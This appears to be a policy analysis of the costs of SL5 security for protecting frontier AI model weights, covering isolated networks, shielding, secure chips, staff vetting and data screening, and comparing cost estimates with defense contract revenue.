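The dispute over defense work worth hundreds of millions of dollars also endangered several times as much commercial revenue. Rao estimated that the government's actions could cost Anthropic "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue across its whole business, because commercial customers with military contracts might drop Claude too. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).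 By September Anthropic was saying that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business.

Anthropic's revenue still rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the designation. The company might have grown faster without the dispute, but losing the Department's business did not leave it short of money.

### Paying for years of security from a contract that can end in weeks

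Suppose Anthropic had planned a two-year, $200 million security program and expected the 2025 agreement to pay for it in equal daily amounts, up to the full ceiling. The agreement began on 15 July 2025 and collapsed on 27 February 2026, after 227 of its 730 days. Anthropic would have received about $62 million and had to find the other $138 million elsewhere. The real shortfall could have been much larger, since the Department had obligated only about $2 million at signing.

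Labs do make commitments that last for years. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with the company over the past year. Its five largest customers account for about a quarter of revenue, so losing a big buyer would hurt it too, but no single official can end most of its sales with one order.

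A lab could try to match uncertain income with costs that it can cancel quickly, but short commitments usually cost more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A lab could also hire outside guards and analysts for a few months at a time, but it would probably pay more for them and would have to vet each new group before trusting them near the weights.

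Equipment and building work fit this kind of income better, because a lab could pay for them with money it has already received and would keep them if the contract ended. It would still need other money to staff and maintain them.

A lab still has to protect its model weights after a defense contract ends. A foreign intelligence service that wanted Claude's weights in February 2026 had at least as much reason to want them in March. So a careful lab would have to plan from the start to pay for security from commercial revenue or investors' money, and treat any defense income as a bonus.

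## What protection against state attackers consists of and why it is expensive

The most detailed public account of what a lab would have to buy is the draft SL5 standard, published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force. The task force started in March 2025 under the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, and about 100 specialists from frontier labs, government and data center companies have worked on its technical side. Lisa Thiergart and colleagues list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer among the contributors, though being listed does not imply endorsement. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Thiergart now runs the effort as a separate organization, which is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs.

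The draft is deliberately incomplete. It adds to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's general catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions will build on the controls that the Department of Defense requires for classified cloud systems. A lab that bought everything in the draft would still need to buy other protections.

Much of the expense comes from assuming that the attacker can defeat any single safeguard. The draft therefore doubles many safeguards. Each link between sites has two encryption devices from different makers, one behind the other. Cables that carry data out of the secure area around the weights run through hardened, alarmed conduits even when the data are encrypted. Shielded racks stand inside shielded rooms. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND,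 the security company Irregular and others, observes that each additional layer of protection becomes much more expensive.

### Four kinds of cost

Thiergart and colleagues do not price their requirements, but the costs fall into four kinds:

- Research costs pay for designs and methods that do not exist yet. Someone pays once, and several labs may be able to use the result.
- Capacity costs grow with the number of chips, racks and buildings.
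- Headcount costs grow with the number of people who need vetting, monitoring or escorts, and they recur every year.
- Speed costs are the progress a lab loses because its researchers have to wait or do without something. Nobody sends an invoice for them.

The table sorts the main items in the draft's five streams.

| Stream | Research | Capacity | Headcount | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Securing long-distance links | Encryption devices and protected cabling at every site | People to carry and guard storage drives | No internet; limits on data leaving |
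| Buildings | Adapting the rules for secure rooms to AI data centers | Shielding, racks and alarms | Secure offices for researchers | No phones or video calls |
| Chips | New security features | Dearer chips, perhaps early replacement | Little | Only approved code runs |
| Staff | Better private vetting | Escorts for repairs | Screening, monitoring and work in pairs | Slower hiring, less sharing of ideas |
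| Supply chain | Detecting poisoned data | Inspecting and testing hardware | Screening suppliers' developers | New data wait for clearance |

### An isolated network

The SL5 network, which has no outside connections, can link several sites, including an office in San Francisco, but each site must meet the full standard. The network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave must fit in one facility.

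As at SL4, hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the cap, but it could be tight. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the lab wants copying them to take at least a year. The enclave can then send out about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16,000 tokens of plain text. About 320 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, would use all of it. A lab with thousands of agents doing research would have to discard most of what they write before it leaves the enclave. The draft suggests stripping out the models' intermediate reasoning and sending only results or plans for experiments.

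Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. This is a serious problem for a lab that trains one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues mention that updates could be physically delivered once a day, but call the idea speculative. If no such method works, the lab would need to put all the chips for a training run in one place.

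The isolation also prevents a lab from selling access over the internet to a model on this network. The draft is mainly for labs whose best model is close to automating AI research, at which point using the model internally may be worth more than selling access to it. A lab that depends on sales of its best model would lose revenue in addition to bearing the four kinds of cost. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, that it was an open question whether labs could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

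### Shielded buildings

Any room with access to the SL5 network must follow the main construction rules for the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following an authorized person in.

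Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal the data it is processing, so the rooms that house it need shielding and specially conditioned power. The racks in a weight enclave need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Every power cable and cooling duct through the shell is a possible leak, and AI data centers need a great deal of power and cooling.

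Shielding costs grow mainly with computing capacity, since a bigger data center has more racks and a larger shell. The cost of secure offices grows with headcount. The price also depends on whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding and whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The draft doesn't settle either question.

### Chips with built-in protection

Labs train and run their models on specialized chips called accelerators. Each accelerator sits in a server controlled by an ordinary processor, called the host. The host can normally read the accelerator's memory, so an attacker who takes over the host can read the weights.

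The draft requires accelerators that keep the weights safe even then. The accelerator receives encrypted data and blocks the host's access to its memory before decrypting them. It encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. It also encrypts its communication with other accelerators, detects physical tampering and runs only code with an approved digital signature.

In March 2026 no commercial accelerator met all these requirements, as far as Thiergart and colleagues could tell. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs generally do not cover physical attacks. Existing chips also cannot stop an attacker from running approved operations in an order that leaks data. One research design addresses this by checking the sequence of operations. A lab could instead combine operations into larger blocks and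 verify each block in advance. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the lab's software more complicated.

The chip maker pays the design cost once and would presumably recover it by charging more for each chip. A lab could pay much more if it had to replace accelerators it already owned.

### Vetted staff who work in pairs

Under the draft, a lab sorts its staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. The lab rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Depending on their level, staff may have to report foreign contacts and travel plans and accept limits on later jobs.

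Only people at the highest level can enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The two-person rule doubles some staffing. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours a week, and keeping two there takes 8.4, before holidays and sick leave.

An outside technician replacing a failed part needs an escort too, so each repair ties up two of the lab's most heavily vetted employees. More machines mean more repairs, so part of the staff cost grows with computing capacity.

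### Inspected hardware and screened data

A state can tamper with equipment before the lab receives it. Under the draft, a lab has to assess its suppliers continuously and make sure subcontractors accept the same security terms. It inspects critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. It also tests a sample of its accelerators to confirm that their security features work. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, which leaves labs relying on checks like these.

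Thiergart and colleagues treat data as a supply that attackers can contaminate, for example by planting text that teaches a model harmful hidden behavior. They would therefore hold outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, and have people review what the software flags. But the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. In their draft, they recommend that labs invest in research on the problem but concede that the necessary breakthroughs may not come.

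### Why the slow items come first

A chip's security features have to be in its design before tapeout, when the maker sends the finished design for manufacturing. A lab that asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. Shielding is also easier to install during construction. Adding it to a working data center could mean removing racks and rerouting cables and ducts while expensive chips sit idle.

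The draft therefore starts with buildings, chips and the organization needed to vet staff. The task force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives an activation time of three to six months. A lab that prepares early might pay for an SL5-ready building and never need it.

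Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that creating the option to activate SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. If so, a lab pays for research and construction early, but most of the slowdown comes only when it activates SL5. This seems mostly right, although engineers who spend years preparing for SL5 are not doing other work in that time.

The target date looks optimistic. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need government support. Counted from their paper's publication in July 2026, five years would end in mid-2031 at the earliest. The Institute for Security and Technology most wants labs to have SL5 by the time AI automates AI research, but it thinks they are unlikely to reach it by then without a change of course.

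### Lost research speed

AI researchers work largely by trial and error. They change a program, run it, study the result and try again, and SL5 would make each round slower.

Inside a weight enclave, nobody may write and run code interactively. Every program must first pass testing and receive a digital signature. If approval took two hours, a researcher could try at most four versions of a program in an eight-hour day, however many chips were free. The delay would most hinder work that needs direct access to the weights, such as repairing a training run that has gone wrong. It would also slow interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally and is part of the effort to make AI safe.

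Isolation causes other delays. A researcher who needs a new dataset or piece of software from outside has to wait for screening. Secure rooms have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, so researchers have to leave the room to make a video call.

Compartments, which limit people to the information their job requires, slow work less visibly, because one team can spend weeks on an idea that another has already seen fail. Thiergart warned that the extreme compartments typical of US government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI labs, considered government clearances too slow for the industry, and doubted that frontier engineers would move to remote data centers. These judgments come from someone who has worked closely with the labs, but they are not measurements, and public estimates of the slowdown are lacking.

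OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025. If SL5 slowed all of this work by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, OpenAI would lose about $1.9 billion worth of research a year, valued at cost. If SL5 slowed only half of the work by 10%, the loss would be about $1 billion a year.

If security measures slowed the lab's progress by 10%, it would be about 37 days behind after a year. This delay could matter more than the money. If the leading model changes every month, as Emil Michael of the Department of Defense says, a lab delayed by five weeks could lose its lead and some of its customers.

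OpenAI would have to spend about $2.1 billion more to complete the same research at the slower pace, and the money might not recover the lost time. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they do not help a researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next. New staff would need vetting before they could help, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit any of those given access to the weights.

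A lab can shorten some of the waits by spending more money. It could hire more people to review code or have AI systems review it, although Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to fool AI reviewers.

The task force hopes to limit the slowdown by keeping the strictest rules inside the weight enclaves. Elsewhere on the SL5 network, researchers and AI systems can run experimental code without full human review if it runs in a confined environment. Less sensitive models can stay outside the enclaves. Researchers can also work from secure offices in cities instead of moving to the data center.

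Thiergart also wants labs to radically simplify their systems, since less code gives attackers fewer openings and leaves less to check. This would be a large job, because leading labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines, according to Nevo. The mock data centers may show how much these measures help, but no frontier lab has yet done its everyday research under SL5 rules.

### What money alone cannot buy

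Labs need the government's help to meet some SL5 requirements, most clearly staff vetting. A lab can question applicants and search records legally open to private employers, but it cannot search intelligence files for signs that a foreign service has recruited someone.

California law also makes vetting harder for the many labs based there. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the applicant request a copy of the report. A spy who applied would therefore learn what the lab knew. The article proposes that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress override the relevant parts of state law. Nevo also thinks exceptions to employment law may be necessary and cites the rules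 for nuclear power as a precedent.

Experts differ on whether SL5 is possible without such help. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could be enough. Gekker and colleagues say SL5 needs secure sites and counterintelligence support that companies cannot provide for themselves. Several of them work at Irregular, which sells security services to labs and governments and could profit from the partnerships they recommend, as the paper discloses. But RAND had also expected in 2024 that companies would need such help to reach SL5.

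The government also controls some useful equipment and skills:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the draft requires, but only agencies and their contractors can get them.
- Companies can use the Trusted Foundry program, a network of vetted chip suppliers, only if they work for the government.
- The government has withheld some technology for protecting hardware against tampering.
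- NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA could test a lab's defenses with secret software flaws and spying techniques that commercial testers lack.

A lab may be able to manage without some of these. For example, it could use commercial encryption devices, though it is unclear whether they are good enough against the most capable states.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include help with vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". But the memorandum depends on Congress for funding and gives companies no right to this help.

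Government involvement could slow research further. On 12 June 2026, about a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Just Security, Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

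About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Most of them could probably keep working on the best models if government vetting judged people by their contacts and conduct. But if it excluded people by nationality, labs could lose many of the researchers they depend on and slow down by much more than 10%.

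## Estimates of the cost in dollars

No audited or agreed price for SL5 appears to be public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that closing the gaps in model weight security would require "substantial investments in hardware, software, personnel, and facility security". Thiergart and colleagues list what a lab would have to buy but do not give the cost.

A government feasibility study could estimate the cost of an SL5 data center. In 2025 Nevo proposed that the Departments of Defense and Energy and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation conduct one, drawing up construction requirements and looking for existing facilities to convert. It is unclear whether the agencies began. The closest published works address other questions. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), covers threats and gaps in defenses, and RAND's *Evaluating Potential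 Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assesses the power supply at 17 Energy Department sites.

The labs do not seem to publish their security budgets either, but headcount allows a rough guess. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) reports that Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024, with plans to double the team. Fifty people at an illustrative $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year. Ladish placed Anthropic between SL2 and SL3, so this figure is of little use for estimating the cost of SL5.

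### One proposal and one guess

The most authoritative public estimate is Nevo's, at "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centers. Writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, he suggested that the government pay for small pilot facilities before building at full scale. The government would own the full-scale centers and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

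He led RAND's 2024 study and knows the requirements well. But he gave no breakdown and did not say how many facilities the money would buy or how much computing power they would have. The phrase could mean anything from $20 billion to $90 billion.

Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February 2024 talk, he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, but said he did not have a well-calibrated estimate.

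If security took up a third of spending, it would cost Anthropic about $17 billion a year, based on its projected 2026 spending, and OpenAI about $11 billion, based on its 2025 spending. If the labs kept up all their other spending, security would have to equal half of that spending to make up a third of the new total. For Anthropic, that would be $26 billion.

These sums are probably far too high. Lab budgets have grown mainly because labs buy more computing power, and only part of the cost of SL5 grows with it. A lab has to design a vetting program once, whether it spends $3 billion a year or $50 billion. A third of $3 billion is $1 billion, which the calculation below suggests is a believable yearly cost for SL5. Ladish's fraction may therefore have been reasonable for a lab of that size but too high for a much bigger one.

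### What a lab would buy anyway

An ordinary AI data center costs tens of billions of dollars, so Nevo's "tens of billions" is not necessarily the price of security alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and spending in AI, puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion in *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It expects Microsoft's Fairwater site to cost more than $100 billion. Most of this money pays for chips, power equipment and cooling, which a lab needs whether or not a foreign state wants its weights.

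*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint AI project for the United States and its allies, with a five-gigawatt data center that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Five ordinary one-gigawatt data centers would cost about as much, so this figure doesn't show how much security would add to the cost.

The incremental cost of SL5 is how much more a secure facility costs than an ordinary one with the same computing power. For example, if Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars means $44 billion, and protection adds 10% to the ordinary price, then $4 billion of the total is for security and the other $40 billion is for the data center.

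This subtraction works only if the secure facility replaces an ordinary one. If a lab or the government builds it in addition to what was already planned, the whole $44 billion is new spending. Even then, the full amount counts as a security cost only if the facility stands idle until an emergency, because otherwise the extra chips can train and run models. Nevo imagined a partly similar role for the pilot facilities, which would do sensitive work for government clients but could also take in a model found after training to need much stronger protection.

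### The price of a gigawatt

The industry describes the size of a data center by its electrical power. One gigawatt would supply about a million US homes.

A starting price of $40 billion per gigawatt is reasonable if the gigawatt counts only the servers' power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion on that basis, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, electrical equipment and cooling. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of the whole facility's power, because cooling and other equipment use some of the electricity.

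The research firm Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion, while Nvidia estimates $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thinks Nvidia's figure reflects later, more expensive chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the cost at nearly $40 billion, though it relies partly on a consultancy's estimate.

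### Three surcharges

How much SL5 would add to this price is much harder to estimate, because nobody has built an SL5 data center of this size. The surcharges in the table are unsourced assumptions that deliberately cover a wide range. The last column shows how much more the land, buildings, power and cooling would cost if the surcharge fell entirely on them, using Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion for those items.

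| Assumed surcharge | Extra cost for one gigawatt | Rise in non-hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 billion | 14% |
| 10% | $4 billion | 29% |
| 30% | $12 billion | 86% |

A surcharge of 5% could be enough if shielding is cheap at scale and chip makers spread the cost of new security features over many customers. That is consistent with the argument of Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that security is expensive more because it slows companies down than because of what they have to buy. But he gives no figures, and the racks and rooms in the draft SL5 standard go well beyond the direct costs he lists, which are hiring and purchases of hardware and software.

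The surcharge also depends on what the lab wants to protect. Thiergart and colleagues would apply different construction rules to a facility that guards only against theft of weights and encryption keys than to one that also guards against sabotage or theft of research methods. A lab with the narrower aim could presumably build for less.

More expensive chips could push the surcharge towards 30%. Cloud companies rent out machines with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so the machine's operator cannot read it. Creative Strategies' *Confidential AI* reports that customers in regulated industries pay 20% to 30% more for such machines. A similar premium on $30 billion of hardware would be $6 billion to $9 billion. This is weak evidence, because the consultancy calls its figure a working estimate and rental prices include the seller's profit. But the chips now on sale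 do not meet the SL5 requirements, and chips that do may cost more.

The surcharge could exceed even 30%, because all three estimates assume that the lab plans for SL5 before it builds. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls planning ahead more cost-effective than adding security later. A lab that had to replace all its computing hardware halfway through the hardware's useful life would write off about $15 billion per gigawatt, before paying for any shielding.

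### How this compares with ordinary security

*Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a paper for the Security Industry Association, reports that physical security, such as fences, cameras, locks and alarms, accounts for 5% or less of data center construction budgets, and sometimes less than 1% when large companies build at scale.

Ordinary security costs $140 million to $700 million per gigawatt, or 1% to 5% of Epoch AI's $14 billion figure. The percentages apply to that figure rather than to $40 billion because Dunton's chart of a typical build budget covers land, the building shell, electrical systems, cooling, fire suppression and fitting out, but has no entry for chips or servers. Taking 5% of $40 billion would overstate the cost at $2 billion, the same as the lowest SL5 surcharge.

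The lowest surcharge would add almost three times what a generous operator now spends on physical security, and about 14 times what a company that spends 1% does. Dunton, who runs a security firm, thinks that current budgets are too small even for ordinary threats. Her figures also leave out software, staff vetting and protection against stray radio signals, so they cannot be used to estimate what SL5 should cost. They do suggest that even a 5% surcharge is a large increase over normal practice.

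### From construction cost to yearly cost

If a lab spreads the $4 billion from the 10% surcharge evenly over five years, it pays $0.8 billion a year. Five years is roughly how long the chips stay useful, though buildings last much longer.

A more careful method includes the cost of capital. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center converts each dollar spent on servers into a yearly cost of 24 cents, and each dollar spent on buildings into 13 cents. At those rates, a $4 billion investment would cost $0.96 billion a year if it all went into servers and $0.52 billion if it all went into buildings. The simple estimate of $0.8 billion lies between the two.

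If SL5 requires 500 more staff at $400,000 each, including benefits and overheads, that adds $0.2 billion a year. About 250 of them could keep two people at each of 30 posts around the clock, leaving the other half for vetting, monitoring, code review and escorting repair crews.

Research, the most speculative item, is assumed to cost $1 billion over five years, which adds $0.2 billion a year. This would pay for chip features, methods of screening data and the other things that do not exist yet. Labs could also share this cost more easily than any other. Brundage points out that governments, philanthropists and companies could pay for different parts of the work and publish the results. If four labs split the cost equally, each would save $150 million a year.

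The middle case then comes to $1.2 billion a year, or $6 billion over five years. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running an ordinary one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, so SL5 would raise that cost by about 14%. The calculation leaves out the cost of slower research. For OpenAI, the 10% slowdown used earlier as an illustration would cost more than all the items included in the calculation combined.

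### A small facility that only runs models

A lab or an agency could start with a much smaller facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities for inference (running a finished model rather than training one). The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as intended.

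RAND thinks that operators could build such a facility today with proven technology. Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL5 is at least five years away, but the inference facility is easier to secure because its software is fixed, few people may enter it, and it has limited connections to the outside. A training cluster could not work under those limits because researchers change the code every day.

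RAND's summary of the design gives no price, so the low case is also a calculation. At $40 million per megawatt, an ordinary version of a pilot with five megawatts of server power would cost $200 million. By Bernstein's figures, it would hold about 30 of Nvidia's large server racks, with some 2,100 accelerators. Woodward and Rogoyski give a similar estimate for a country that wants its own computers to run AI models for government and critical infrastructure: tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, without SL5 protection.

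A small site has fewer racks over which to spread the cost of secure entrances, alarms and design work, so this estimate assumes that SL5 doubles the price. The extra $200 million, spread over five years, is $40 million a year. A hundred more staff would cost another $40 million a year, and $20 million could pay for design and testing, for a total of $100 million a year. If the pilot is extra capacity that nobody would otherwise have bought, the $200 million price without SL5 counts as well, and the total rises to $140 million a year.

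The table puts the pilot next to the three gigawatt cases, which all use the same assumptions about staff and research.

| Case | Extra construction and hardware | Yearly cost over five years | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: five-megawatt inference pilot | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| One gigawatt, 5% surcharge | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | $4 billion |
| Middle: one gigawatt, 10% surcharge | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
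| High: one gigawatt, 30% surcharge | $12 billion | $2.8 billion | $14 billion |

The pilot is cheap partly because it protects only one copy of a model's weights. Other copies exist on the cluster that trained the model and, for a lab's best models, usually at the many sites that run them. Securing the pilot's copy does not help if a spy can copy the weights from one of those places, so the lab would have to keep every other copy equally safe or delete it. The pilot makes more sense as a test of the technology, or as a place to run a model that the military has trained further on secret data and that exists nowhere else.

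### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle case of $1.2 billion a year and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower value and yearly cost | Higher value and yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is the facility extra capacity? | No: $1.2 billion | Yes: $9.2 billion |
| Server power to protect | 0.1 gigawatts: $0.5 billion | 5 gigawatts: $4.4 billion |
| SL5 surcharge | 5%: $0.8 billion | 30%: $2.8 billion |
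| Years over which to spread construction | 7: $1.0 billion | 3: $1.7 billion |
| Ordinary cost per gigawatt | $30 billion: $1.0 billion | $60 billion: $1.6 billion |
| Extra staff | 250: $1.1 billion | 1,000: $1.4 billion |
| Research per year | $0.1 billion: $1.1 billion | $0.4 billion: $1.4 billion |

The estimated cost depends most on whether it includes the ordinary data center. This accounting choice explains most of the gap between Nevo's "tens of billions" and the $4 billion in the middle case, and the two figures do not contradict each other.

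The cost also depends on how much computing power a lab protects. A lab might keep only its most sensitive model in a 0.1-gigawatt enclave and leave its other machines at a lower security level, or it might decide that everything from training to internal research needs the enclave's level of protection. A 10% surcharge on the $70 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend within 12 months would be about $7 billion. Better engineering estimates for shielding and chips would make the surcharge less uncertain, but they would not settle how much computing power a lab needs to protect at the higher level.

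Staff numbers and research budgets have little effect on the total at this scale, but they matter far more for the pilot, where staff, design and testing make up 60% of the yearly cost.

### Why the attacker's $1 billion is not the price

RAND's SL5 attacker can spend up to $1 billion on one operation, and the middle-case estimate for defense is $1.2 billion a year. The two figures are similar only by coincidence, because the attacker pays for a single operation and needs only one way in, while the lab has to guard every way in, every year, against each state that might try.

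An AI company also has to worry about other companies' defenses. Ladish cites the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers stole many of the plans by breaking into less secure companies on the project and moving from there into others.

There is no fixed ratio between the cost of an attack and the cost of stopping it. A hardware limit on outgoing data may be cheap to install, and an attacker who spends another $100 million still cannot pull terabytes through it any faster. Preventing bribery, however, can cost more than the bribe, because a state might win over one employee for a few million dollars while the lab has to vet and monitor hundreds of people.

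Brundage suggests a different goal, making it much more expensive to steal the weights than to train an equivalent model. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about $1 billion, and he expected training runs to cost more than that soon. A state that would otherwise spend $10 billion on its own model has reason to spend well over $1 billion on stealing one, and a facility built to stop RAND's attacker might not stop a state spending that much.

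## How much of the cost contract income could cover

If a lab received the full $200 million from its 2025 agreement and spent it all on security, it could pay about 8% of the middle SL5 estimate for as long as the agreement lasted, or the yearly cost of the small pilot facility. Both figures overstate what the income could cover, because the Department of Defense obligated only 1% of the ceiling at signing and a lab has to spend part of any payment on the contracted work.

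### Contract income next to the three cost cases

The table compares yearly income with yearly cost. It spreads the money from the 2025 agreements evenly over two years, and construction costs over five. The costs are for the five-megawatt pilot and for one gigawatt with a 10% or 30% surcharge. The last row uses the range implied by Anthropic's court filings of March 2026.

| Income | Amount per year | Share of low case ($0.1 billion a year) | Share of middle case ($1.2 billion a year) | Share of high case ($2.8 billion a year) |
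|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million obligated to one lab | $1 million | 1% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| $200 million ceiling for one lab | $100 million | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| All four ceilings pooled ($800 million) | $400 million | 400% | 33% | 14% |
| One lab's total defense income | $200 million to $900 million | 200% to 900% | 17% to 75% | 7% to 32% |

The pooled row assumes that four competing labs share one secure facility and trust each other enough to keep their weights there. If each lab builds its own, the four contract ceilings have to cover four facilities, and the share of the middle-case cost they cover falls back to 8%.

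Construction is a one-off, upfront cost, so it is fairer to compare it with the total value of an agreement. The middle case needs $4 billion of extra construction and hardware. One agreement's full ceiling would cover 5% of that, all four ceilings would cover 20%, and the $2 million obligated would cover 0.05%. In the high case, which needs $12 billion, one ceiling would cover less than 2%. A single ceiling is enough only for the pilot, which needs $200 million of extra construction and hardware, and it would leave nothing for staff.

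The yearly figures also don't account for the agreement ending. Over five years, the middle case costs $6 billion, and a lab that received its full $200 million in the first two years would cover 3% of that. The same income would cover 40% of the pilot, which costs $500 million over five years.

The last row of the table is the most favorable to the contracts. A lab that earned $900 million a year from defense would take in three quarters of the middle-case cost. But $900 million is the top of a wide range, and Anthropic has since lost most of its defense business. The $900 million is also revenue, and most of a lab's revenue already goes to other expenses.

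### The work comes first

Besides the briefings, seminars and exercises, all four 2025 agreements include the "iterative refinement" of frontier models for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept. Some of the briefings are classified, so the people giving them presumably need clearances. Five people doing this work at $400,000 a year each, the illustrative rate used for the cost cases, would within a year use up the $2 million obligated at signing, before any spending on computing power, so there may well have been nothing left over.

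The contribution margin is the revenue left after these direct costs. The labs do not appear to publish one for their defense work. The Government Accountability Office might be able to calculate it, because prototype agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments must give the office access to records, according to the Department of Defense's *OT Guide* (2023).

Anthropic's company-wide accounts give a rough idea of how much contract income could be left after computing costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion and its computing costs at $5.6 billion, which leaves 52% of revenue. Two quarters earlier, this margin was negative, because Anthropic took in only 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. The measure is crude because it leaves out staff costs and may include computing power for training new models,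 which is not a direct cost of any one contract.

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher margin, 85%. If that figure covers the whole business, it must exclude much of the cost of computing, which took 48% of revenue in the second quarter. It can still serve as a high estimate of the share of revenue a lab keeps from selling access to a finished model.

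Defense work probably earns a lower margin than ordinary commercial work. An ordinary customer sends requests to shared servers and needs little help, while the Department wants custom prototypes and engineers on site. A classified system also needs its own machines, which sit idle when the military is not using them. The 40% contribution margin is an assumption and may be too high for this kind of work.

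### The revenue needed to pay for SL5

A lab will not spend all of its contribution margin on security, because the same money has to pay for research, management and the next model. The contract revenue it needs is therefore much larger than the security bill:

R = C / (m × s)

R is the yearly contract revenue, C is the yearly cost of security, m is the contribution margin, and s is the share of that margin that the lab spends on security. After direct costs, the lab has m × R left and spends s × m × R on security. Setting that amount equal to C gives R = C / (s × m).

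Suppose security costs $1 billion a year, contracts have a 40% margin, and the lab spends a quarter of that margin on security. Ten cents of each contract dollar then go to security, so the lab needs $10 billion a year in contract revenue to cover the cost. In the middle case, where security costs $1.2 billion a year, it needs $12 billion.

The next table starts from the $10 billion result and changes one input at a time.

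| Input | Starting value | Less revenue needed | More revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly security cost (C) | $1 billion | $0.1 billion: $1 billion | $2.8 billion: $28 billion |
| Contribution margin (m) | 40% | 85%: $4.7 billion | 20%: $20 billion |
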